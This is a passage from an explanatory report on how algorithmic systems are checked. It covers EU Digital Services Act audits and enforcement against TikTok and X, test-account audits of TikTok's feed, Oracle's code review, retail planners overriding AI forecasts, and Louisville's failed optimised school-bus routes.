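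Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which draws on most of these reports, found that auditors left unwarranted gaps, seemed reluctant to interpret the law and failed to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. Some reports usefully revealed the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance. These benchmarks can decide the result. For example, a company will pass if it defines its "main parameters" as the five signals it already lists in its terms.

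The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared how auditors handled the rules on recommender systems and found that an audit's value depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined key terms. The institute also complained that the audit reports gave too little information about data, measures and methods.

The method matters because auditors can check the same statement more or less thoroughly. Suppose a platform states that viewing time is its most important signal. An auditor could confirm that the sentence appears in the terms, ask an engineer whether it is true, or read the code that combines the predictions. She could also rerun 10,000 past rankings without viewing time, do the same for each of the other signals, and compare how many rankings changed. Finding the sentence in the terms would show only that the company had published it, while the reruns would test whether it was right.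 Neither would uncover heating unless the auditor also asked about staff decisions.

X (2025) published an 86-page audit report covering August 2024 to June 2025, with an appendix listing the auditor's test procedures, when they were carried out and their results. X had changed auditors since the first round, while the other platforms kept theirs. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had given negative opinions on matters that the European Commission was investigating, including X's management of systemic risks. An auditor that a platform chooses and pays has a reason to avoid offending it, though the change does not prove that X was punishing criticism.

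A comparison by KPMG, which itself audits platforms, found that in the second round the auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation, particularly complaint handling and the treatment of reports from trusted organisations. The Commission's requests for information concentrated instead on systemic risks and recommender systems. The difference may arise because auditors can count late replies to complaints but have no agreed way to measure whether a company has explained its ranking.

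### The Commission's cases against TikTok and X

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against very large platforms, opened its main case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Two parts of the case concern missing data. In May 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the rules on advertising transparency, which require platforms to keep a public library of the advertisements they show. It later accepted binding commitments from TikTok on this. In October 2025 it published preliminary findings on researchers' access to data, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

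In February 2026 the European Commission came closer to examining the ranking itself. It provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommender system broke the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thought that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). According to PPC Land, the same case covers the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps leading a user further into one kind of content. The Commission had opened another case in December 2024, on election risks linked to TikTok's recommender system, after Romania annulled its presidential election.

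The February findings concern the feed's possible effects on people and whether TikTok had studied them. The Commission could prove its case without explaining why the models rank any particular video highly. That makes the law easier to enforce against an opaque system, but the public might learn little more about how the ranking works from a final decision against TikTok.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros for the misleading design of its paid checkmark, a deficient advertising library and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. This was the first major fine under the Act, and it did not concern why X ranks one post above another. The Commission was still investigating X's recommender system separately, and in January 2026 it extended that investigation to the new Grok-based ranking.

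### Audits with test accounts

Researchers who lack a company's data can create their own accounts, make them behave in a planned way and record what the feed shows. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts, each with an assigned interest in gaming, food or both. Each account watched about 500 videos a day over several days. The feed usually began to favour the assigned interest within the first 200 videos.

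Testing how a user's behaviour affects TikTok's recommendations requires a baseline, because two accounts that behave identically still receive different videos. Suppose two such accounts share 60 of their next 100 videos. A third account behaves the same way but also likes every cooking video, and it shares only 45 with the first. The likes probably account for about 15 of the 55 videos that differ, since identical accounts already differ by 40. With only three accounts, even the 15 could be due to chance, so researchers have to repeat the test many times.

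Researchers also have to avoid changing the feed when they inspect it, because TikTok's videos start automatically and viewing one can influence later recommendations. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), the researchers trained 25 accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning. To check whether the training had worked, they requested a list of ten recommended videos from TikTok's servers and ended the session before any could play. They collected an average of about 60 recommendations per account, and excluded accounts whose feeds still didn't show the intended leaning after further training. This exclusion was reasonable for studying whether politics affects the comments people see, but a study of how easily TikTok detects someone's politics would need to include those accounts.

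Researchers can use a language model to make their accounts behave more realistically, but the results then depend partly on how well the model imitates people. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a language model to predict how a user with a given opinion would respond to a video, based on information such as its description and transcript. This is closer to human behaviour than a rule such as "watch every video with this hashtag". The researchers also routed the accounts' traffic through home internet connections in the United States so that the accounts would look like those of American users.

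The findings may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier tests, which took about nine person-months. The results had changed significantly after three years. The researchers also obtained the data TikTok held on their automated accounts, which suggested that the recommender might have ignored the accounts' deliberate actions in some tests. Following another account did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary users. Auditors using the website could therefore conclude that follows have little effect on the ranking when TikTok had never registered them.

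Most earlier audits used TikTok's website, although people mainly watch on their phones. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a method for testing the mobile app and studies whether controls such as "Not interested" change the feed. It notes that a detectable change may still be smaller than users expect. If pressing the button reduced diet videos from 20 in every hundred to 16, a large enough audit would find an effect, but a user trying to avoid diet videos would reasonably think the button did not work.

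Test accounts can show how the feed responds to behaviour but are poorly suited to detecting heating. By the playbook's figure, an account that watched 500 videos a day would see five to ten heated ones, and researchers could not tell these from videos that had become popular without help.

### Oracle's review of the code

The American government wanted to know whether China could use TikTok to influence what Americans saw. In August 2022 the cloud computing company Oracle began "regular vetting and validation" of TikTok's recommendation and moderation models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported. TikTok told legislators in Maryland that Oracle would inspect all source code entering a secure environment for American users, and that no code could run there without review.

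That month TikTok also made its last offer of a formal security agreement. Oracle would have had 180 days for its first review of the code, and the government could have ordered TikTok to suspend its American service in certain circumstances. According to RouteNote, TikTok said after the Forbes report that the agreement would make its promotion of videos auditable. The government rejected the offer. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the appeals court upheld the law that December.

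One of the government's objections was the amount of code. Senator Markey's office gives an estimate of two billion lines for TikTok's algorithms, more than 3,000 times as many as X had published by September 2025. A person reading 1,000 lines every working day would need about 8,000 years. TikTok argued that standard industry methods could speed up the review. Software can find known security faults and show what has changed since the last version, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether a ranking rule had an improper purpose.

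The other objection would apply even if Oracle could check every line. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) argued that China could use heating to promote content of its choice, and that a review of the code would not show whether staff were using the feature for ordinary business. For example, someone at a platform who wanted fewer people to see videos of a protest could do it in several ways:

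| Method | Where an inspector could find evidence |
|---|---|
| Write a rule that halves the score of any video with the protest's hashtag | Source code |
| Add protest videos to a list of videos whose scores an existing rule halves | The list, which may be stored outside the code |
| Heat other videos so that they take the protest videos' places | Records of staff requests |
| Delete likes for protest videos from the training data | The original data, and possibly tests of the trained model |

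A code reviewer could find the hashtag rule, see that the list existed and ask for its contents. But the heating code would be the same whether staff were promoting singers or crowding out a protest, and the reviewer could not tell from the training code that someone had deleted the likes. Oracle was better placed than the readers of X's published code, because it ran the servers and could in principle have inspected data stored outside the code.

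The Justice Department added that nobody could tell in real time from the feed whether a video appeared because Americans liked it, because staff thought it newsworthy or because China had ordered it. This is convincing for a single video, but over several months an inspector with complete records of staff decisions could compare the promoted videos with the stated reasons and look for a political pattern. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted the government's view that it could neither trust ByteDance to comply nor monitor the company's compliance.

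The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but said that ByteDance and TikTok had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. The court found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. The known cases of heating in the Forbes report served commercial or personal purposes.

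### Retraining under the joint venture

In December 2025 ByteDance signed agreements to hand control of TikTok's American operations to a joint venture whose investors include Oracle. Reuters' *What is so special about TikTok's algorithm?* (2025) describes continuing uncertainty about the algorithm's future. In an announcement published by the investment firm Silver Lake, the venture promises to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud and review the source code continually with Oracle's help. The venture also has authority over content moderation in the United States.

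Retraining changes the model's weights. In the protest example, a new model trained on complete data would no longer have the bias caused by the deleted likes. The hashtag rule would remain, because it is in the code that adjusts the model's scores. If the venture trained the new model to predict the same things as before, such as viewing time, the model would also keep any preference for videos that hold people's attention. If the venture only adjusted ByteDance's weights, some of what the old model had learned could remain.

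Michael Sobolik, a critic of the deal, told PBS that the real concern was what the algorithm emphasised or censored, rather than the data used to train it. He believed that China would keep control of those decisions, and said that TikTok had significantly boosted pro-Hamas content after the attacks on Israel in October 2023. High view counts would not establish that claim, because they could also come from users' own interest in the war, or from models responding to that interest without any instruction from staff.

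Four months after the deal took effect, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the joint venture and to Oracle to ask how the safeguards worked. He complained to Oracle that little was known about its role and that it had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. The public does not know whether Oracle examines the records of promoted videos as well as the code. Oracle would need those records to find out how staff were using heating. It may have good security reasons for keeping some of its methods private.

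## Planners who override retail forecasts

A retailer's planners work every day with software that predicts how much of each product a shop will sell and turns the prediction into an order. They can override the software by changing the prediction or the order quantity before the order goes out. *Opening the “Black Box”* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2023) points out that planners are usually still responsible for empty shelves, and that managers are unlikely to accept an AI system's decision as an excuse. Planners therefore have good reason to ask why the software produced a particular number, but the answer may involve thousands of variables and many layers of calculation.

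### From forecast to order

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

order = forecast + safety stock − stock on hand

Safety stock is the extra quantity a retailer keeps in case demand is higher than the forecast. The right amount depends on how far forecasts usually miss and how much it costs to run out or have stock left over. If a shop buys a product for €2 and sells it for €5, it loses €3 of profit when a customer finds the shelf empty, and perhaps €1 in storage and price cuts on each unit left over.

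Researchers call this choice the newsvendor problem, and *Construal Level and Cognitive Reflection in Newsvendor Games* (2025) describes it with the same two kinds of cost. The most profitable stock level covers all demand in 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of weeks. If demand follows a bell curve, as *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) assumes, that level is 0.67 standard deviations above the forecast. With a standard deviation of 30 units, the safety stock is about 20 units.

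Suppose the shop usually orders 100 units, and the planner's screen now shows "order 140". The table gives three possible reasons.

| Situation | Forecast | Safety stock | Stock on hand | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual week | 120 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Sales rise before a public holiday | 160 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| A typing error in old sales data makes past forecasts look less accurate | 120 | 60 | 40 | 140 |
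| The stock record omits 40 units in the back room | 120 | 20 | 0 | 140 |

If the holiday explains the order, the model has learned a real pattern from earlier years and the planner should leave the order alone. If the cause is the typing error or the missing stock, the order would leave the shop with 40 units too many. A planner who sees only the final number cannot tell which of these caused it.

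Any developer could show the planner the forecast, the safety stock and the stock on hand, so the order is not inherently opaque under the three-question test, even if the screen shows nothing else. With all three numbers, the planner could discover the missing stock by checking the back room. A forecast of 160 would still be ambiguous, because the model might have wrongly treated one café's bulk purchase last week as the start of a trend. To rule that out, the planner needs to know which data raised the forecast.

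A system could also learn to choose the order directly from past sales and other data, leaving no separate forecast to inspect. Columbia Business School describes research on inventory at Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace. One of the researchers recommends building structured inventory logic into the AI's decisions as a practical way to get good results. This hybrid could also preserve some steps that a planner can check.

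### When a worse forecast makes more money

An override can make a forecast less accurate and still raise profit. Suppose a simpler system has no safety stock and orders exactly what it forecasts, 100 units every week. The planner raises the forecast to 120. A lost sale still costs €3 and a leftover unit €1, and each week starts with empty shelves.

| Demand | Error at 100 | Cost at 100 | Error at 120 | Cost at 120 |
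|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | €10 | 30 | €30 |
| 100 | 0 | €0 | 20 | €20 |
| 110 | 10 | €30 | 10 | €10 |
| 130 | 30 | €90 | 10 | €30 |
| Average error or total cost | 12.5 | €130 | 17.5 | €90 |

The override saves the shop €40 over the four weeks, but a researcher who measured accuracy would count it as a mistake because it raises the average error from 12.5 to 17.5 units.

The planner in this example has no information about demand that the model lacks. Her override saves money because the system did not account for the higher cost of a lost sale. If the system already added 20 units of safety stock, the same override would raise the order to 140 and the cost would go back up to €130. So a planner has to know both where the forecast came from and what happens to it after she changes it.

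*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a 2026 statement from operations management researchers, argues that AI built only to minimise prediction error misses what matters most in a supply chain, the quality of decisions. Most field studies of overrides, however, have measured accuracy, which is easier to calculate from company records.

### Thirty million grocery forecasts

In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) examined 30 million AI forecasts for a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners' changes to these forecasts did not make them more accurate on average.

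KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* that the planners changed about 5 per cent of the forecasts, or some 1.5 million. Only half of the changes improved the forecasts. This is a poor result, since the planners presumably changed the forecasts they thought most needed correction.

Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, and the increases were often wrong. They tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the software had already taken into account. For example, if the software forecasts that a discount will raise sales from 100 to 150, a planner who adds another 50 per cent for the same discount gets 225. Large cuts were generally more accurate. When planners had information that the software lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of improving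 the forecast rose to more than 70 per cent.

Recorded sales can make a planner's cut to a forecast look more accurate than it was. If a planner lowers a forecast from 100 to 60 and the shop stocks only 60, it cannot sell more than 60 even if 100 customers want the product. The lower forecast then appears perfect. Anyone comparing forecasts with sales has to allow for days when the shop sold out.

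*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that planners' adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved the forecasts. The paper found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

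Planners may also change forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews research suggesting that some do it to show they have checked the number or to appear competent. In one British pharmaceutical company, managers adjusted forecasts to satisfy colleagues who liked smooth-looking charts that followed past sales too closely. Explaining the model would do little to prevent such overrides.

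Managers may also change when an order goes out. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers kept postponing orders the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

### Two experiments with car parts

A company's records do not show how much profit it would have made if it had ignored an override, so Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured this in an experiment with an American car parts retailer, published in 2020. The retailer's software flagged underperforming products for removal from shops, but its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the researchers followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted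 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. They raised it by more than 23 per cent for parts still new to the market, but the overall effect was negative because most parts were older.

The researchers' explanation is that the software had no sales history for new parts, but the buyers could ask suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships usually replace its parts and order them from the manufacturers, so a manufacturer may know that a part fails at a high rate before independent shops sell many. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers talked about such things all the time.

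*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a car parts chain, where merchants could change the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. Their changes raised profit by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with using the unadjusted forecast.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the tenth of products with the highest earnings the year before accounted for about two thirds of the net gain from overrides, and the top fifth for 97 per cent. Overrides reduced profit among some of the lower earners. Yet merchants changed forecasts for 79 per cent of low-earning established products, compared with 82 per cent of high-earning ones. The chain could probably have kept nearly all the gain by asking merchants to review only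 the highest-earning products.

The same figures show that average accuracy can hide the merchants' contribution. For established products as a whole, the squared forecast error was almost the same with overrides (2.25) as without them (2.26). But the overrides seem to have improved forecasts for the higher-earning half of these products and worsened them for the other half. Profit rose in the first group and did not detectably change in the second.

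### Testing whether the merchants knew something

The appendix also describes how to check whether overrides contain useful knowledge. Suppose a model's forecast is 20 units too high for one product and 20 too low for another. A merchant who lowers the first by 10 and raises the second by 10 halves both errors. One who makes the opposite changes increases both errors to 30. Changes in the right direction can also do harm if they are too large, since changes of 50 would overshoot and leave errors of 30.

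For many products, the calculation is:

new variance = model's error variance + variance of changes + 2 × covariance

The covariance measures whether the merchants' changes rise with the model's errors. It has to be negative for the overrides to help, because a merchant should lower a forecast that is too high. It also has to be large enough to outweigh the variation that the changes add. Random changes have a covariance near zero, so they make the forecasts worse.

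In the experiment, the changes on their own would have added about 2,361 to the variance. Twice the covariance was about −4,130, so the variance fell by roughly 1,768. The average change was only 0.32, which means the merchants were not just raising or lowering every forecast to correct a constant bias. They either had information that the model lacked or had noticed which kinds of product it regularly got wrong, but the calculation does not show which.

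### Why the experiments disagree

The two car-parts experiments probably produced opposite results partly because they let people change different things. In the first, buyers could only accept or reject the removal of a product. A buyer who thought a part would sell slightly better than the software predicted had to either ignore that belief or keep the part on the shelves. In the later experiment, a merchant with the same belief could raise the forecast by 10 per cent and let the algorithm decide whether the part was worth stocking. The first experiment also involved only products the software had already rated as weak.

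In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) varied how much people were involved in forecasting. They worked with a multinational maker of everyday consumer goods that forecast what one of China's largest online retailers would need. Each forecast went through six steps, and 15 experienced forecasters could check it against promotions, available stock and changes in marketing.

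The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three groups for 50 weeks. The software handled 873 products alone. People could intervene at two steps for another 746, the steps that set the retailer's share of demand and the balance between the supplier's forecast and the retailer's own. They could intervene at all six steps for the remaining 269. The table shows the estimated forecast errors. New products are those launched less than six months earlier.

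| People intervene at | New, 2 weeks ahead | New, 13 weeks ahead | Established, 2 weeks ahead | Established, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Two steps | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| All six steps | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Planners who intervened at every step halved the error in 13-week forecasts for established products, but more than doubled it for new products in both two-week and 13-week forecasts. Intervening at two steps worked best for two-week forecasts of established products. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people overreact to recent fluctuations in short-term forecasts but can use their knowledge of a product's life cycle in longer-term ones.

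The result for new products is the opposite of the result for car parts. The better explanation is a difference in what people knew. The car-parts merchants may have heard from suppliers about demand that was missing from the software's data. The consumer-goods software already received the online retailer's demand signals and promotion schedule, so its forecasters may have had less to add about a new shampoo or snack. The choice between measuring accuracy and measuring profit cannot explain the reversal, because in the later car-parts experiment overrides also cut the squared error for new products by more than half, from 5.98 to 2.35.

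Feddersen cites an older study that supports this explanation. It compared practitioners who knew the particular products with others who knew only the industry, and found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate.

The evidence from China has limits. The researchers analysed only the final week, in April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic had disrupted ordinary shopping. About a quarter of the products were new, so the group with the most human involvement probably included only around 70 new ones. The experiment supports the conclusion that the benefit of intervention depends on the product and the period, but it is weaker evidence that people should never adjust forecasts for new products.

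### How the label "AI" changes overrides

A planner may also change a forecast because of what she believes about the software. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and a field study of about 575,000 observations at a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

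In the laboratory, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius told people that a forecast came from either AI or a traditional model, while keeping its performance the same. The label alone had no significant effect, according to their published abstract. But when a forecast performed poorly, people reacted more strongly if they thought it came from AI. At the retailer, users made larger changes to AI forecasts overall, and they also reacted more strongly when those forecasts performed poorly.

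The researchers think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. The laboratory results are better evidence for this than the field study, because the retailer changed the forecasting system as well as its name. Its planners might have made larger changes to the forecasts simply because they were unfamiliar with the new software.

The experiments show that the label changed how people responded to the same performance. Users generally raised forecasts that had been too low and lowered those that had been too high, and they made smaller changes as the software improved. A larger change could reduce the error or overshoot. If an AI forecast is always 20 units too low, a planner who adds 15 does better than one who adds 5.

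One bad week is weak evidence against a model. If its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 30 units, it will miss by more than 60 in about one week in twenty even when nothing is wrong. A planner who cuts next week's order because of such a miss is reacting to chance. A better reason to cut the order is information the model may lack, such as a rival shop opening across the road.

### Whether explanations help planners

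The grocery researchers recommended helping planners understand how the system makes its forecasts, so that they could tell when to intervene. The suggestion is reasonable, but there is little research on explanations for demand planners, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhu, Christensen and colleagues. They propose a definition of explainability suited to planners without technical training, but do not test whether explanations improve planners' decisions.

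*From XAI to Stories* (2026) gives a sample explanation that a planner might see. It uses Shapley values to explain why a weekly sales forecast is €242,700 rather than the baseline of about €235,000. A promotion adds about €7,000, last week's sales €4,000, a public holiday €3,500 and the time of year €400. Sales from earlier weeks lower the forecast.

The explanation would help a planner who was about to raise the forecast for the holiday, because it shows that the forecast already includes the holiday's effect. But it lists the promotion as the main driver, even though the figures add up only if the earlier weeks together subtract about €7,200. The typical forecast error it gives is €16,800, more than twice the effect of the promotion. A planner could understand the whole explanation and still have no good reason to believe that sales will be nearer €242,700 than €235,000.

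*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations of Shapley values improve decisions. The five experiments used 60 weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made the judgments in place of non-expert readers. Across 2,730 judgments, the explanations did not improve accuracy on any task.

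In one task, the judges estimated the size of a forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time when they had the Shapley values and the model's accuracy figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48 per cent of the time, so the judges did badly whatever information they had. This makes the task a poor test of how much an explanation could help someone who understood the subject.

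More worryingly, a control experiment indicated that extra text raised the judges' confidence whether or not it was useful. Explanations also made the judges less likely to notice when a forecast was unreliable because its inputs were unlike the model's training data. In retail, such inputs might come from the first week of a strike or pandemic, when a planner most needs to intervene.

These experiments used language models instead of planners and electricity use instead of retail demand, so they can only suggest what might happen in a shop. But Lukassen and colleagues cite similar findings from studies of people in other fields. In one study, explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations without improving the combined performance of the people and the AI. In another, Shapley values and a related method led to less accurate decisions than the raw data alone.

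Feddersen tested explanations of retail forecasts on workers recruited online, using sales data from Walmart. One version of the software showed only the forecast. A second split the forecast into an underlying trend, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and special events, which add up to the total. A third also let users change each part.

Users who saw the parts of the forecast made fewer harmful changes, and their changes were less erratic. But users who could also adjust the parts did worst. Without training, they may have found the choices overwhelming. They could also easily have counted something twice, for example by raising both the weekly cycle and the events for the same busy Saturday. Users were most satisfied with the version that showed only the forecast, so a company that asked its planners which version they preferred might have chosen one that led to more harmful changes.

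The online workers knew nothing about the shops, so the experiment could measure whether an explanation discouraged bad overrides but not whether it helped a planner use private knowledge. To test the latter, a retailer would have to give explanations to a random selection of its own planners and compare the profit from their orders with the profit from the other planners' orders.

### Separating knowledge from distrust

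A retailer can learn more from overrides if it asks planners to record a reason and saves the model's inputs. If a planner gives a discount as the reason and the model has already counted that discount, the software can warn her before the order goes out. If the reason is a street festival that is not in the inputs, the planner probably has useful information that the model lacks. The retailer can then check whether festivals raise sales as much as its planners expect.

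Another approach is to let the software learn how much weight to give a planner's judgment. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested a method called Human-Guided Learning in a laboratory experiment and a field study. According to Walton College's *Using automation as a tool in forecasting*, the planner identifies special events that the model could not otherwise account for. The method combines the planner's judgment with the model's prediction, using weights learned from data. If the model predicts 100 units, the planner expects 160 and the planner's judgment gets a weight of 0.4, the combined forecast is 124.

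This method was more accurate than four established ways of combining people and software, including letting planners change the final forecast. Planners can contribute a fact without working out its exact effect on sales. The method is less useful for unprecedented events, because there is no record of how accurate planners' judgments of such events have been.

A retailer could also keep running experiments like Kesavan and Kushwaha's, ignoring a small random share of overrides and comparing the profits. It would lose some money whenever it ignored a good override, but it would learn which overrides were worth following without having to work out whether each planner had acted on knowledge or distrust.

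## Louisville's school buses and the explanation of optimised plans

A retail planner who doubts an order can check the three numbers behind it. An optimiser's plan for a fleet of vehicles is harder to analyse, even when its objective and all its constraints are written down. In August 2023 the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, began using bus routes made with optimisation software. WDRB (2023) reported that on the first day some buses never came and some children got home at almost 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools for more than a week.

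### Why truck A passes its nearest customer

Suppose two trucks must each visit one of two customers, at these costs:

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 1 | 2 |
| Truck B | 2 | 4 |

Truck A's cheapest trip is to customer 1. But if A goes there, truck B has to visit customer 2, and the total cost is 1 + 4 = 5. If A visits customer 2 and B visits customer 1, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The best plan therefore gives A the more expensive trip, which adds 1 to A's cost but saves 2 on B's. A dispatcher who looked only at truck A would not see why, because the reason is the high cost of B's trip to customer 2.

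With two trucks and two customers, the dispatcher can compare both plans. With 50 trucks and 50 customers there are 50! possible pairings, a number with 65 digits. A computer can find the cheapest pairing in a fraction of a second without listing them all, but the reason for one truck's detour may involve dozens of others. Truck A might give up its customer to truck B because B's next-best customer has to go to truck C, and so on.

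Proving that such a plan is the cheapest is easier than explaining why it looks odd. Suppose truck A has a price of 0, truck B a price of 1, customer 1 a price of 1 and customer 2 a price of 2. Every trip in the table costs at least the price of its truck plus the price of its customer. Every plan uses both trucks and serves both customers, so no plan can cost less than 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. For 50 trucks, the same proof needs 100 prices and 2,500 checks. It would convince a mathematician that the plan is optimal, but a dispatcher would still not know why truck A drove past. School bus plans also involve chains of stops, limited seats and a choice of start times, and they usually have no proof this short.

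### What AlphaRoute's software minimised

Jefferson County Public Schools had about 93,000 students and too few bus drivers. For August 2023, it changed which schools families could choose, when schools started and how the buses ran, all at once. The company AlphaRoute planned the start times and routes. The district had run 770 routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's July 2023 plan used 567 buses.

The fullest account is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit that the district commissioned and published in March 2024. The auditors conducted 101 interviews and examined routing data and GPS records. Few district staff had kept written notes, so parts of the account depend on people's memories.

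The district told AlphaRoute that its main objective was to increase efficiency in order to improve students' experience, for example through later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute recorded this as reducing the number of buses and moving certain groups of schools to earlier or later times. The auditors objected that this left out crowding and long rides. An optimiser gives weight only to what is in its objective or constraints. If the model does not penalise longer rides, the software will lengthen a ride, within the limit, whenever that saves a bus.

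People also interpreted one of the limits differently. The district's answers allowed buses to reach a school up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some staff told the auditors that they had meant this for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute's reports showed 40 minutes as generally acceptable. A person might read such an allowance as a last resort, but a mathematical model treats it as an ordinary option unless someone adds a penalty for using it.

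AlphaRoute also asked how long things take. The table shows some of the district's answers and the values that AlphaRoute later noted beside them.

| Question | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later value |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Extra seconds per student | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 | 5 |
| Minutes to arrive before the opening bell | "15-20?" | 5 |

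The auditors took the question marks to mean that the official who answered did not know the figures in use. They thought AlphaRoute's changes made it easier to cut the number of buses but harder for drivers to finish the routes on time.

The rest of the audit's data can be used to estimate the size of the effect. AlphaRoute's plan had 33,363 stops for mornings and afternoons together. In January 2024 the buses made nearly 1,500 runs each morning, and drivers had counted about 51,000 morning passengers the month before. An average morning run therefore had roughly 11 stops and 34 students. With the district's figures, boarding would take 11 × 60 + 34 × 10 = 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. With AlphaRoute's, it would take half as long. If the district's guesses were right, an average run would finish more than eight minutes late even without traffic delays.

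### How delays build

A bus that makes several runs in a morning can carry a delay from one to the next. Its lateness at the end of a run is:

lateness = overrun on this run + (lateness after the previous run − slack between the runs)

Slack is spare time in the schedule, and the bracketed term is zero if the slack is larger than the earlier delay. Suppose each of three runs takes 10 minutes longer than planned.

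| Slack between runs | Late after run 1 | Late after run 2 | Late after run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Slack prevents delays from growing, but a bus that waits 10 minutes between runs cannot carry anyone during that time. Software that minimises the number of buses will remove slack wherever doing so frees a bus, unless a constraint requires it.

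Louisville's drivers had been used to two runs each morning and two each afternoon. By January 2024, 382 of 554 morning buses made three or more runs, and 324 of 564 afternoon buses made four or more. In 335 cases, the plan required an afternoon bus to collect students from two or more schools that finished at the same time, so it was bound to be late for at least one of them.

GPS records from 9 August fit the pattern of growing delays. Among buses with recorded arrivals, 45 per cent were late for schools starting at 7:40, 74 per cent for those starting at 8:40, and more than 80 per cent for those starting at 9:40. In the afternoon, 16 per cent came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. The auditors warn that the system may have wrongly recorded some buses as late, because the district had not properly set up the boundaries around its schools.

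Nearly half of the buses were already late for the first group of schools, so delays carried over from earlier runs cannot be the whole explanation. Many drivers were also new to their areas. Their route sheets had grown from about 12 pages to more than 30 and lacked directions to the first stop.

Another explanation from AlphaRoute was that the system gained 5,000 stops after the company delivered the plan, and that on some routes nobody had updated the travel times or the bus's later trips. This could have caused the kind of delay shown in the table. However, the auditors found that staff had needed to add many of these stops to correct the plan, which had largely left out two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 students entitled to stay at their old schools. The audit's estimates for six kinds of correction add up to 5,018 stops, almost the entire increase. The auditors made these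 estimates after AlphaRoute had published its total, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither the company nor the district could say exactly why each stop had been added.

### The warnings and the people who could check

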